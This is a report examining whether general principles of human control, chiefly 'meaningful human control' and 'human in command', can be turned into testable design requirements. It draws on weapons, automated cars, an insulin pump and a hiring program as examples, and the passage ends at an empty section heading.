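# Can general concepts of human control guide the design of complex technological systems?

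## What do "human in command" and "meaningful human control" ask for?

"Meaningful human control" and "human in command" are principles for governing automated systems, which are machines and software that carry out tasks or make decisions with little human input. Meaningful human control requires people to keep enough control over a system to direct it and to answer for what it does. Human in command requires people to decide whether, when and how to use a system, and to oversee its overall effects. Campaigners, advisory bodies, trade unions and employers have invoked one or the other for weapons, cars, medicine and artificial intelligence (AI) in general.

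An automated insulin pump is a small example of the kind of system the principles have to cover. A person with type 1 diabetes wears a glucose sensor and a pump. About every five minutes, a program takes a reading from the sensor, predicts the patient's blood sugar and adjusts the flow of insulin. The patient can pause the pump and, on most models, enters each meal. The doctor chooses the settings. Designers at the manufacturer wrote the program and capped the dose it can give, and a regulator decided that the company could sell the device, and for which patients. At three in the morning, the pump keeps dosing while the patient is asleep and the other three are elsewhere. There is a case for saying that any one of the four controls the pump, and some case for saying that nobody does at that moment.

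### Where the phrases come from

"Meaningful human control" came into policy through an argument about weapons. In March 2013, a British defence minister, Lord Astor of Hever, promised the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". A month later, *Killer Robots* (2013), by the British campaign group Article 36, compared this promise with the Ministry of Defence's 2011 doctrine. The doctrine described an unmanned aircraft that searches an area for a type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor. The ministry wrote that letting the aircraft fire based on its own sensor data would be only "a small technical step" and could be entirely legal. So a government could promise human control and still leave room for an attack that no person had approved.

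The word "meaningful" was meant to limit what counts as human control. Article 36 listed three minimum requirements. First, the operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, the reasons for suggesting a target, the aims of the mission and the likely effects of the weapon. Second, a person must start the attack by a positive action. Third, those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. These requirements applied to each individual attack, so a person who only sets the limits of a mission in advance does not have enough control. Two years later, Article 36 (2015) wrote that control has to be more than "a person pressing a button when instructed by a computer".

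Article 36 also knew that some weapons already fired automatically, such as the guns that protect ships against missiles. Defenders of these weapons argue that the operator stays in control by understanding the sensor and limiting where and for how long it is switched on. Article 36 complained that the doctrine gave no guidance on how to set those limits, but it did not propose any figures itself. Its call for "meaningful human control" began partly as a request for others to define the phrase.

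The phrase "meaningful human control" spread quickly and became less precise. In the same year, Christof Heyns, a UN special rapporteur, asked the Human Rights Council for "meaningful control over weapons of war", which refers to weapons rather than individual attacks, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Stance on Autonomous Killer Robots is 'Meaningless' says Campaign Group*. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, warned that people were using the phrase without saying whether they meant control over a weapon system, its critical functions or each attack. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) recounts that the phrase was a central theme of the UN's talks on autonomous weapons by 2014. From there it spread to automated driving, medical diagnosis and the ethics of AI in general. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave it a theoretical basis in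 two conditions, tracking and tracing, which tie a system's behaviour to human reasons and to a responsible person respectively. Liu and Xu find that people broadly agree on the ideal but that no definition is generally accepted.

The change of setting matters because an attack is a fairly natural unit for judging control: we can ask whether a person understood and chose each attack. A car on a motorway and an insulin pump have no such unit. Control over the pump could mean control over each five-minute dose, over a night, or over the whole course of treatment, and these require very different devices.

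"Human in command" originated separately, in European debates about work and society. The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), which advises the EU's institutions on behalf of employers, workers and other civil society groups, adopted its opinion *Artificial Intelligence* (2017) on 31 May of that year. The vote was 159 to 3 with 14 abstentions, according to the opinion's Polish edition, *Sztuczna inteligencja* (2017). The committee recommended a human-in-command approach in which machines remain machines and people can keep control over them at all times.

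Catelijne Muller, who drafted the opinion, had something wider in mind than the weapons debate. In the EESC's press release, *Artificial Intelligence*, she said that people should also decide "if, when and how AI is used" in everyday life, including which jobs, care and medical decisions to hand over at all. The EESC wanted society to settle which decisions AI may make and when a person should step in. It also wanted workers to help develop the systems they would work with, so that they kept enough autonomy and control.

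Muller also gave the phrase another sense. Agence Europe's *EESC says EU has something to say on artificial intelligence* reports her proposal that people should make high-risk decisions themselves, perhaps with a machine's help. A machine could make other decisions if a human could explain its reasons, which required someone "in command". Being able to explain a machine's decisions is separate from being able to choose whether to use it. A hospital board could choose whether to use insulin pumps, for example, without being able to explain the pumps' decisions.

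### In the loop, on the loop, in command

In April 2019 a group of experts that the European Commission had appointed, the High-Level Expert Group on AI, placed human in command beside two older terms from automation. The group had received more than 500 comments on its draft, according to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). The finished guidelines were non-binding, as the Commission pointed out in *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019), where it endorsed all three approaches. Pratesi and Siebert, in *Human Agency and Oversight*, reproduce the group's definitions:

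- **Human in the loop**: people are able to intervene in every decision cycle of the system.
- **Human on the loop**: people are able to intervene during the design of the system and to monitor its operation.
- **Human in command**: people are able to oversee the system's overall activity, including its economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and to decide when and how to use it in any particular situation. They may decide against using it, set how much discretion its users have, or make sure that someone can override it.

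The group added that intervention in every cycle is in many cases "neither possible nor desirable". The pump, for example, makes an adjustment every five minutes, or 288 a day. A patient who had to attend to each one could not sleep properly and would probably dose worse than the program does.

These definitions vary between sources. Most writers now use "on the loop" for a person who monitors a running system and can intervene, leaving out the design stage, as this report does from here on. For "in the loop", the Spanish government's open data portal, datos.gob.es (2026), describes an AI that makes suggestions and a person who validates or corrects them before anything happens, whereas the expert group asked only that a person be able to intervene. An engineer who followed the expert group would give the pump a cancel button. One who followed the Spanish page would build a pump that waits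 for approval, which would leave a sleeping patient without insulin.

The three terms also do not form a scale from more control to less. The guidelines list the power to override under human in command, but a person in the loop would need it too, and a single pump could satisfy all three definitions or just one. Under the guidelines, the less oversight people can exercise over a system, the more testing and the stricter governance it needs. The Commission illustrated proportionate oversight by comparing a program that might recommend an unsuitable book with one that might misdiagnose a cancer, which needs more supervision. Neither the rule nor the example specifies how much testing, governance or supervision a given system needs.

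### Narrow and broad control

Much of the confusion comes from using "control" in two senses. In the narrow sense, control means that one operator can perceive what one machine is doing and change it in time. In the broad sense, control belongs to designers, companies, regulators and the public, who decide what kinds of machine exist, what those machines may do and who has to put up with them. "In the loop" and "on the loop" are mostly narrow ideas, and "human in command" is mostly a broad one. "Meaningful human control" has been used in both senses. Article 36 wanted an operator to start each attack, whereas Liu and Xu use the term for a philosophy of control under which people can remain responsible without operating the system directly or constantly.

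A British case shows why the broad kind of control needs separate attention. In 2020 the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school-leavers' grades based on their schools' past results. About 40 percent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and disadvantaged students fared worst, according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which checks how EU institutions handle personal data. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm. Letting an official correct individual grades would probably not have helped much, because the problem lay in the rule and in who could change it.

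The EDPS's subject is human oversight, in which a person, the overseer, is assigned to monitor an automated system and intervene to reduce its risks. Oversight is a means to control, and a more concrete idea than either principle. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) includes override buttons within easy reach, a maximum workload for each shift and the authority to halt a whole system without fear of reprisal. According to the checklist, a system that needs frequent intervention to work properly has a faulty design, and it should not enter service until its designers have dealt with the risks.

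The EDPS uses "meaningful" in a different sense from Article 36. For the EDPS, oversight is meaningful when a person's involvement improves the decisions and is more than a formality. Article 36 wanted someone who understood an attack, chose it and could answer for it. Oversight can improve decisions without making anyone answerable for them. For example, an alarm that wakes the patient in time improves dosing, but it leaves open who should answer for the night when the alarm fails.

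A responsibility gap is a harm that an automated system causes and for which nobody can fairly be held responsible. Suppose the sensor reads too high one night and the pump delivers too much insulin. The patient was asleep, the doctor had chosen sensible settings, the designers had tested for every sensor fault they knew of, and the regulator had followed its procedures. A court might still make the manufacturer pay, because product liability often requires no proof of fault, but a manufacturer can owe compensation without being to blame. Muller did not think such gaps would arise. "There will always be a natural person to pursue", she told Agence Europe, and the EESC opposed legal personality for robots and AI partly because it would weaken the preventive effect of liability law. People who ask for meaningful human control tend to be less confident. They think somebody has to arrange matters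 beforehand so that such a person exists.

This is harder to arrange in a complex system, meaning one whose behaviour depends on interactions among many technical, human and organisational parts. Even the pump can be one. Its sensor may come from a different company, its alarm may sound through the patient's phone, and its settings depend on how often the clinic has time for an appointment. A phone update that silences the alarm would make the pump more dangerous, even though the people who built, prescribed and approved it had changed nothing.

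### The question

These terms are still in use. On 16 November 2026, the European Commission's scientific and ethics advisers issued a joint statement on the next phase of AI that calls for "meaningful human oversight", according to DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026). In September, a UK parliamentary committee had warned that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop is not enough, in a passage on automated decisions that Crick quotes in *Human rights in the loop* (2026). Military writers also still recommend meaningful human control, including Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (2026).

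Groups that disagree about regulation can both endorse human in command. The European Trade Union Confederation wants a new EU law on AI at work to guarantee human in command, with a right of challenge for workers, according to industriAll Europe, a federation of industrial unions. The employers' group in the EESC also appealed to human in command, but argued that the EU already has the laws it needs and should enforce them, according to BIA's *EESC Employers' Group Lodges Counter-Opinion*. Both may be sincere, but someone who knew only that a company accepted the principle could not predict what rights its workers would have or what its software would do when a worker objected.

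Whether that is a defect depends on whether the principles are meant to guide design or mainly to raise ethical questions and assign responsibility. One view is that general principles can become design requirements, meaning statements of what a system must do or be that are precise enough to test. Another is that only rules for a particular domain or use, such as landing an aircraft or dosing insulin, can be that precise. A third is that the general concept serves ethical and political purposes, and that it is a mistake to expect engineering requirements from it.

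## What must a principle supply before engineers can build from it?

Engineers build from requirements, and they have fairly strict rules for writing them. The international standard *Systems and software engineering* (ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148, 2018) says that a requirement expresses a need in a "very specific, precise and unambiguous manner". INCOSE (2023), the professional body for systems engineers, lists nine characteristics of a good requirement, and three of them matter most for human control. A requirement is unambiguous if everyone who has to use it will read it the same way. It is feasible if someone can meet it at acceptable risk within limits of cost, schedule, technology, law, ethics and safety. It is verifiable if someone can show, to the satisfaction of whoever approves the system, that the system meets it.

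INCOSE also lists words to avoid, including "appropriate", "adequate", "sufficient", "effective" and "reasonable", and escape clauses such as "where possible". "Meaningful" is not on the list but would belong there. Article 36's demand that operators have adequate information about a target area would also fail this test because it uses "adequate", though Article 36 was writing for diplomats rather than engineers.

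Suppose the principle for the insulin pump is that the patient must be able to stop it. A usable requirement might be that the pump shall stop delivering insulin within two seconds of a press on the stop button. A tester can check that with a stopwatch. But somebody had to decide on the two-second limit, on a button rather than a phone app, and on letting anyone who can reach the button stop the pump. SEBoK's *System Requirements Definition*, part of a reference work for systems engineers, states that every requirement represents an engineering decision.

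### From value to requirement

The philosopher Ibo van de Poel has proposed a tool, called a values hierarchy, for making such decisions visible. Its top level contains values, such as privacy or safety. The middle level contains norms, which state what respecting a value means in a particular setting, and the bottom level contains design requirements.

The Delft Design for Values Institute's *From Vague Social / Ethical Values to Concrete Design Requirements* (2018) recounts a lecture in which Van de Poel used the example of a housing system for hens. The value is animal welfare, and one norm under it is that a hen should have enough living space. The requirements under that norm include at least 450 square centimetres of floor per hen and a height of 40 centimetres over at least 65 percent of the area. An inspector can check both with a tape measure. But 450 square centimetres is less than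 three-quarters of a sheet of A4 paper, and the number does not follow from the idea of animal welfare. Someone who cares about hens could just as well ask for twice as much. An audience member asked whether a designer who cares about animal welfare should be designing battery cages at all. Van de Poel agreed that the question was important but said that his approach did not cover it, whereas under human in command that question comes first.

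Designers also have to decide what a value means before they specify it for a particular design, because people may understand it differently. *Design for values* (Van de Poel, 2024) calls this earlier step conceptualising the value, and gives the example of a health app that has to respect privacy. If privacy means secrecy, the app should collect as little data as possible and delete it after a while. If it means control over one's own information, the app needs a screen where users choose who sees what, and a database that records their choices. Privacy can also mean that information is shared only where that fits the setting, so that a doctor may see a test result but an employer may not. The designers then have to establish those norms beforehand and build them into the app.

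"Control" can have at least three meanings. For a programmed drug pump, it could mean the power to stop a dose, an understanding of why the program chose it, or a record that lets someone account for it later. The first requires a stop button, the second a display and the third a log, and a pump could have any one of these without the other two.

Designers can also work up the hierarchy by asking what an existing requirement is for, which may uncover a norm that nobody had written down. People who disagree can each draw up their own hierarchy to find out whether they differ about the value, the norm or only a number in the requirement. They may even agree on the requirements while disagreeing about the values, and van de Poel thinks that agreement is sometimes enough.

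### Intervening in time

Take the principle that a person must be able to intervene in time. Most people would accept it for an automated car that hands control back to its driver when it meets something it cannot deal with. It is also easy to turn into an inequality:

time from alert to harm ≥ time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act

Suppose that a car travels at 30 metres per second, or 108 kilometres per hour, and that its sensors can see 150 metres ahead. If it alerts the driver the moment it detects a stationary obstacle, the driver has 150 ÷ 30 = 5 seconds. Suppose also that the driver needs one second to notice the alert, three to look up and understand the road, one to decide and two to steer into the next lane. The total is seven seconds, so neither the driver nor the car can comply. These numbers are made up, but regulators have had to choose real ones,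 such as the ten seconds' notice that some automated cars must give.

The designers could slow the car to about 21 metres per second, so that it takes just over seven seconds to cover 150 metres. They could keep the speed and fit sensors with a range of 210 metres. Or they could have the car brake or steer without the driver. A slower car makes the trip longer for its passengers and may hold up the traffic behind it. Better sensors, if they exist, cost the buyer money. A car that handles the emergency alone makes everyone on the road depend on the manufacturer's software. Designers cannot tell from the principle which of these drawbacks to accept.

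It is unclear whether the last design satisfies the principle. It does not if "a person" means the driver, but perhaps it does if it is enough that the passengers can tell the car to pull over at any time, or that the manufacturer can withdraw a faulty model. The requirement also has to say what percentage of drivers must be able to manage seven seconds, because if that is the average, many will be slower. Either 95% or 99.9% would be defensible.

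Still, together with a few measurements, the principle rules out the original car, which a manufacturer might otherwise have sold with an instruction to the driver to stay alert.

### Three failures

A principle can fail to guide a design in three ways, and they need different remedies.

An ambiguous principle can be read in two or more ways, and a definition can settle which one is meant. In Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot points out that meaningful human control could mean that a person launches the weapon, possibly from thousands of miles away, or that a person watches the weapon until impact and can call it off.

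A principle is underdetermined when everyone reads it the same way but several designs satisfy it. A definition does not fix this, because even if we all agree on what "in time" means, the slower car and the car with better sensors both comply. To some extent this is desirable, since INCOSE tells engineers to write requirements that leave the solution open unless there is a reason to constrain it. It becomes a problem when the remaining designs differ in what the principle was supposed to protect. The stop button and the log both give somebody some control over the pump, but only the button helps a patient who feels faint.

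A principle is infeasible when no design can satisfy it. Technology and Society gives the example of defence against incoming rockets. Even a person paying perfect attention needs about half a second to see a problem and act, and the threat often leaves too little time for a human response, so the systems are authorised to fire by themselves. If a person had to approve each interception, there would be no permissible defence against some rockets.

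Whether a requirement is infeasible usually depends on what else people refuse to give up. If the car must travel at 30 metres per second, no available sensor has a range beyond 150 metres, and the driver must remain the backup, then no design works. Relaxing any one of these conditions makes more than one design possible, and the requirements don't determine which to choose. An engineer can show that the demands conflict, but engineering alone does not settle which of them to relax. Critics often complain, fairly, that meaningful human control is vague, but even a perfectly clear version could leave both choices open.

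### Can principles do it alone?

The best-known general case against relying on principles comes from Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*. By then at least 84 initiatives had published ethical principles for AI, and reviewers had found that many of them resembled the four classic principles of medical ethics. Mittelstadt asked whether principles would work as well in AI as they had in medicine, and thought that they probably would not, because AI development lacks four things that medicine has:

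1. Common aims. Doctors and patients both want the patient to get better, and doctors have a legal duty to put the patient first. Developers in private companies owe their main duty to shareholders.
2. A professional history. Doctors have argued about good conduct for centuries and written down detailed norms, often after scandals. Software engineers' codes of ethics are short and theoretical by comparison.
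3. Proven methods for translating principles into practice, such as ethics committees that review difficult cases.
4. Accountability. A doctor can lose the licence to practise, whereas most programmers never needed one.

The lack of methods affects design most directly. Mittelstadt argues that nobody can deduce norms or requirements from a principle without considering the technology, its use and local norms. Each step from principle to requirement involves a normative decision that needs its own justification, so broad agreement on the principle does not extend to the requirement. For example, even if everyone agrees that drivers must be able to intervene in time, that agreement does not support giving them seven seconds rather than ten.

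He also thinks people may agree on the principles less than they seem to. Concepts such as fairness and dignity have several reasonable but conflicting meanings, and the conflict appears only when somebody tries to apply them. The agreement between Europe's unions and employers on "human in command" seems to be an example. *From What to How* (2019), a review of tools for putting AI ethics into practice, likewise finds a large gap between principles and practice, and attributes it partly to people interpreting the components of each principle differently.

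Parts of the argument are now out of date. Mittelstadt wrote that AI had no unified legal framework, and that a principled approach could count as successful if one emerged from AI ethics with clear duties towards users. The EU has since passed its AI Act, though it is debatable whether the Act creates such duties. The comparison with medicine was always weaker for products such as insulin pumps and aircraft, whose makers already answered to regulators. The point about translation has held up better. Nair and Anish (2026), in *From Regulation to Requirements*, still describe turning legal text into software requirements as largely manual and prone to error.

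A natural reply is that every safety goal starts out general. "The bridge must not collapse" is no more precise than "a person must be able to intervene in time", yet engineers have refined it into loads, materials and inspection intervals. In Standard 29148, a "parent" requirement gives rise to "child" requirements, and engineers record the links so that they can trace each one back to its source. Some safety analysts similarly start with the losses they want to prevent and work down through the controls meant to prevent them. For defence, *From AI ethics principles to practices* (Taddeo, Blanchard and Thomas, 2024) proposes a three-step method in which an independent ethics board, drawn from several interested groups, interprets the principles and specifies criteria for developing and using AI.

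Mittelstadt could accept most of this. As his title indicates, he objects to relying on principles alone, and he recommends case studies, guidelines for each sector and licences for developers of high-risk systems. The remaining dispute is whether engineers can refine the principle of human control as they refined the goal of bridge safety. Bridge engineers find out that they have refined the goal badly when bridges crack or fall down. It is less clear what would reveal a bad refinement of human control. Accident figures would not be enough, because a car that never let anyone intervene might crash less often than one that did. Unless people can agree on some other sign that control is present, they could refine the principle for years without knowing whether they were making progress.

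### Three tests

Whether a principle guides design is partly an empirical question, and we can put three tests to any attempt to make one do so.

**Do independent teams derive similar requirements?** If they do not, the teams' own assumptions are determining much of the design. The Oxford Uehiro blog's *Strict-ish liability* describes an experiment in which 52 programmers, working separately, each wrote a program to enforce speed limits using the same recording of a car's speed during an hour-long commute. The programs ranged from issuing no tickets to issuing one for every sensor reading above the limit. The law did not specify whether a continuous stretch of speeding was one offence or many, and a few extra sentences might have brought the programs much closer together. Teams that start from "meaningful human control", which lacks even the number that a speed limit provides, will probably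 diverge at least as much without further instructions.

Similar answers can also be wrong. In *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) asked fifteen teams to turn an extract from US bankruptcy law into software. Nine teams consisted only of computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with a senior law student. Even on the teams with a law student, the tools mostly gave incorrect advice and made the law look harsher than it is, and the participants did not notice. Adding legal expertise was not enough to prevent these errors, though the participants were students working on a short exercise, and professionals might do better.

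Software can now do some of this translation. Nair and Anish used the language model GPT-5 to derive requirements from all 972 clauses of the EU's data protection regulation and its AI Act. On a scale from 1 to 5, human evaluators rated the requirements at 4.60 and 4.45 for completeness but only 3.74 and 3.54 for correctness. Newer models would presumably make fewer mistakes, but some gaps are in the law itself. The data protection regulation gives people a right to have their data erased "without undue delay", and even a model that made no mistakes would need another source for the number of days.

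A principle must also give people a way to check compliance. Some items on the EDPS's checklist are easy to check. For example, an inspector can check the workload per shift once somebody has set the maximum. Freedom from reprisal is harder to check, because an inspector can read the company's policy on it but would struggle to find out whether the staff believe it.

**Do compliant systems do better?** INCOSE separates the question "Did we build it right?" from "Did we build the right thing?", because a system can meet its requirements and still fail to achieve its purpose. A car may give every driver the required seven seconds to respond and still crash because the driver uses them badly. To find out whether a requirement helps, researchers have to compare systems that meet it with systems that do not, and decide beforehand what counts as better. For human control, the criteria should include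 both less harm and having someone who can fairly answer for the harm that still occurs.

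## Can meaningful human control be turned into general design requirements?

The most sustained attempt to derive general design requirements from meaningful human control comes from Delft University of Technology. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argued that policymakers and designers lacked a detailed theory of the principle and so did not know which rules or design guidelines to derive from it. They proposed one, stated as design requirements. They began with weapons but wanted the theory to cover other automated systems. Several of their colleagues have since tried to make it more concrete.

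There is a fairly strong case for trying to turn meaningful human control into general design requirements. People who ask for human control over weapons, cars or insulin pumps seem to want much the same from each. They want the machine to do what people have good reason to want, and they want somebody who can fairly be held responsible when it does not. If so, engineers could work out once what these demands involve and reuse the result, as they reuse general methods for analysing accidents.

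### Guidance control

The theory is rooted in the philosophy of free will. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argued in 1998 that people are morally responsible for an action if they have "guidance control" over it. This requires the process that led to the action to be responsive to reasons, meaning that it enables the person to recognise strong reasons for or against acting, and to act accordingly, in a broad enough range of circumstances. Someone with agoraphobia may see an injured person in the street, agree that they ought to help, and still be unable to leave the house. We would not blame them, because they recognise the reason but cannot act on it.

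The process must also be the person's own. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin has knowingly adopted a random process, so they cannot blame the coin for the result. A victim of brainwashing may respond quite well to reasons, but those reasons belong to somebody else.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an automated system as part of the process through which people act. This lets them apply Fischer and Ravizza's questions about a single mind to the people and the machine together. On this view, a machine can be under human control even if nobody is near it or acts just before it does. A pump, for example, could be under human control while the patient sleeps. But an operator who merely presses a button on cue does not have control, as Article 36 had already argued.

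### Tracking and tracing

The tracking condition adapts the idea of responding to reasons. A system meets it if its behaviour responds, "demonstrably and verifiably", to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. To explain what responding involves, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose you are watching a Wimbledon final and go to make coffee when Federer is about to win. It starts to rain, and the BBC fills the gap with last year's final, which Federer also won. You come back, see him win and switch off the television. Play resumes and he wins the real match too. Your belief is true, but you would have believed the same thing if he had lost. For Nozick, knowledge requires two further things:

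- if the fact were otherwise, you would not believe it;
- if the fact held in somewhat different circumstances, you would still believe it.

An automated system has to track both the facts and the human reasons that bear on them. An insulin pump, for example, must detect that the patient's blood sugar is falling and then cut the insulin, because the patient has a reason not to faint. A pump that detected the fall but kept dosing would fail this requirement, because it would track the facts but not the patient's reason.

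A system can appear to work while relying on the wrong features. One program correctly distinguished wolves from huskies in photographs, but it did so by detecting snow, because most of the wolves in its training photographs stood in snow and the huskies did not. It would have classified a husky in snow as a wolf. Measuring its accuracy on similar photographs would never have revealed the problem. Testers would have to vary the animal and the background separately. They can test a pump or a car in much the same way, by varying what ought to matter and what ought not to, and checking that the behaviour changes only in the first case. Tracking therefore yields a general method of testing, provided somebody has specified what ought to matter.

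A system can also meet the condition with fairly limited technology. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an automated vehicle that cannot deal safely with pedestrians and cyclists. Engineers may still be able to keep it under meaningful human control by including the road in the design and giving the vehicle a separate lane, where it will not meet them.

The tracing condition adapts the idea that the process must be one's own. At least one person who designs, programs, operates or deploys the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. This understanding can come well before the harm. A drunk driver may be incapable of responsible choices when they crash, but we trace responsibility back to the decision to drink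 before driving.

In one military example, programmers know the limits of an autonomous weapon but assume that commanders will answer for its use. The commanders know that they will have to answer for it but overestimate what the weapon can do, because they have had too little training. Nobody both understands the weapon and accepts responsibility for its use, so the system fails the tracing condition and there is a responsibility gap. In another example, a commander knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war but uses it anyway in an unlawful attack, to gain a military advantage. According to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, this weapon meets both conditions, because it does what the commander wants, and she understands it and is plainly to blame. A weapon can therefore be under meaningful human control even when it is used to commit a crime.

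The tracing condition affects design as well as blame. Users have a duty to check beforehand that a system will let them do what they ought to do, and designers have a duty to make that check possible without undue difficulty. For the pump, the requirement could be that the patient can test the alarm from the phone before going to bed. The condition also extends designers' work to training and licensing, since they have to find out whether people are able and motivated to do the job the design gives them.

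Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that designers applying their conditions must still establish whose reasons count, which of those reasons are relevant and how responsive the system has to be. A care robot should probably respond more readily to signs of distress than a robot in a shop, for example, but the theory does not specify how much more.

### Four properties and a hiring program

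Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, tried to bring the two conditions, tracking and tracing, closer to engineering practice. The group of engineers, computer scientists, designers and philosophers brainstormed ways to satisfy them, sorted the ideas into themes and arrived at four properties that a system under meaningful human control should have.

One of the two test cases is an imaginary hiring program. Applicants record answers to set questions on video. The program scores them by relating facial expressions, word choice and tone of voice to traits such as creativity and conscientiousness. Its developers trained it on current employees' interviews and annual performance reviews. The employer chooses a pass mark, and the program lists the applicants who go through to the next round. Applicants do not see their scores, and neither they nor the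 employer gets an explanation. The employer hopes to save money on screening and to hire a more diverse staff.

**An explicit moral operational design domain.** An operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a system is designed to work. For an automated car, these include the type of road, the weather and the other road users. A human driver is responsible outside those conditions. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want designers to add moral limits to the technical ones because a hammer, for example, can be used as a weapon but shouldn't be. In the hiring case, the employer's reasons include reducing discrimination, and the applicants' include having some say in how they present themselves.

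Suppose the employer limits the program to sales jobs and recordings with clear sound. A tester can submit a muffled recording to check that the program passes it to a person without scoring it. They can also compare pass rates between ethnic groups, once somebody has decided how large a difference is acceptable. But testing can't determine whether a company may judge people by their faces at all. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues expect the moral boundaries to remain blurred, and they want people to be able to decide that a system is unacceptable in some settings.

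**Compatible representations.** The people and the program need compatible representations of the task, each other's abilities and who does what. The difficulty here is defining competence, because the program has learned what earned current employees good reviews, which may not be what the new job requires. An engineer could ask several experienced managers to rate the same recordings for teamwork, and measure how closely the program's scores match theirs. If the managers disagree, as they might well about creativity, the program has no stable standard to match, and the employer would have to settle on one or stop scoring that trait.

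**Responsibility matched to ability and authority.** Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues take this rule from earlier work on cooperation between people and machines, and it can be written as an inequality:

ability to control ≥ authority to control ≥ responsibility

A manager should not have authority over something she cannot control, or responsibility for something she has no authority to change. The hiring manager has plenty of authority because she sets the pass mark and decides whom to hire. An engineer could test her ability by placing some strong applicants among those the program rejects and counting how many she reinstates. She would probably reinstate none, because the list she sees contains only people who passed. She would need to see at least a sample of the rejected applicants, with reasons for their scores, before the selection closed.

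**Explicit links between human and machine actions.** Anyone who makes a morally important decision about the system should be aware of their responsibility at the time, and afterwards it should be easy to find the human decisions that led to a given result. The second requirement is easy to test. An auditor could pick a rejected applicant at random and give the company a day to find out who set the pass mark, who chose the training data and who approved the program. Awareness is harder to test, because a signed form doesn't show that the signer was aware of their responsibility. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that this property is stricter than the original tracing condition, but they want it so that others can check whether tracing is possible.

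The hiring program does poorly on these properties, and an engineer could establish that without being an expert in recruitment. Someone who knew only that the company had "a human in the loop" might have approved it. This is good evidence that a general account can guide design. However, every test needed a number or a judgement from outside that account, such as how much agreement with the managers is enough or how many planted applicants the manager must catch. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues likewise say that the metrics and algorithms depend on the system, and that only a close analysis of the situation can establish how much of each property is sufficient.

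They also think a system that completely lacks one of the four properties is not under meaningful human control, and that a system with all four may still fall short. This makes the properties more useful for rejecting designs than for approving them. They also describe meaningful human control itself as necessary but not sufficient for ethical AI. For example, all four properties could be present when an employer wants to discriminate and understands exactly how the program does it.

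### Mapping the people in control

The four properties describe what a controlled system is like, but an engineer also has to find the people and institutions who are supposed to control it. Verdiesen and colleagues drew up a map for this purpose, the Comprehensive Human Oversight framework, after concluding that most accounts concentrated on one operator and one weapon. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, reviews it as one of several approaches related to meaningful human control. It has three layers, for the technology, the people who work with it and the institutions that govern it, and three phases, before, during and after deployment. Together they make nine boxes:

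| | Before deployment | During deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Technical** | Operators can give the system the right goals and limits | Feedback corrects differences between the goal and the result | People can find out what the system did and how |
| **Socio-technical** | Operators understand the system's abilities and set suitable limits | Operators understand what it is doing and supervise it | Operators can explain and account for what it did |
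| **Governance** | Institutions settle who must answer to whom | No established process | A review body can demand an explanation and impose sanctions |

The grid's empty box is useful because it shows where oversight is missing. Verdiesen and colleagues found rules for approving weapons and procedures for reviewing their use, but no process for an institution to oversee them during operation. We can draw the same grid for an insulin pump. A regulator approves the pump beforehand and can investigate after an accident, but using the grid leads us to ask who would notice if a phone update silenced the alarms on thousands of pumps in use. The grid does not specify how quickly they would have to notice. The framework also concentrates on accountability for weapons, which Calvert considers a limitation for other uses.

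Calvert, a transport researcher at Delft, wanted a framework for any domain. He reviewed work on human control in defence, automated driving and health care, consulted six experts about which related concepts to include, and derived nine principles:

1. Distinguish proximal control, by those close to operation, from distal control, by those further away, such as designers and regulators.
2. Satisfy the tracing condition.
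3. Satisfy the tracking condition.
4. Treat the technology, its users and the institutions around it as one system, and identify its parts and how they interact.
5. Use meaningful human control to evaluate systems already in service as well as to design new ones.
6. Keep improving control, both through deliberate changes such as software updates and training, and through what people and machines learn in use.
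7. Involve a broad range of stakeholders in design and evaluation.
8. Make clear who does what when a person and a machine control something jointly.
9. Build in redundancy, so that a single failure does not remove control.

Redundancy is Calvert's addition, since earlier theories of meaningful human control did not include it.

His procedure for applying the principles has five steps, which produce a diagram of the system. The designers first identify the subsystems and mark each as proximal or distal. They then list the people and machines with direct operational control, and consider how well each can exercise it and how that ability could be improved. Next, they list those who influence the system from a distance and how they can change it. For tracing, the designers follow the chain of control from each person to the technology, check that the people in it have the necessary knowledge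 and ability, and look for gaps that training, certification or a backup could fill. For tracking, they work out where human reasons enter the design and how later evaluation can correct it.

A team that followed these steps for the insulin pump would have to include the phone in the diagram. It would then see that the phone's manufacturer can silence the alarm without anyone at the pump company knowing. Following the principle of redundancy, the team could require the pump to sound its own buzzer if the phone does not confirm an alarm within 30 seconds. The team would need medical evidence to set that time limit, but the framework would have helped it find a real hazard and draft most of the requirement.

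It offers much less help with the pump's main job. The hardest decisions in designing the pump are how the patient and the program should share control of the dose, and what the program should respond to. But Calvert considers the details of joint human-machine control "too application specific to be explicitly generalised". His paper doesn't cover the technical design behind tracking, and he leaves designers to define and validate the relevant human reasons for each system. Researchers have developed a way to score tracing for automated driving, but Calvert notes that such measurements seem very specific to their domain.

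### Which reasons, and whose?

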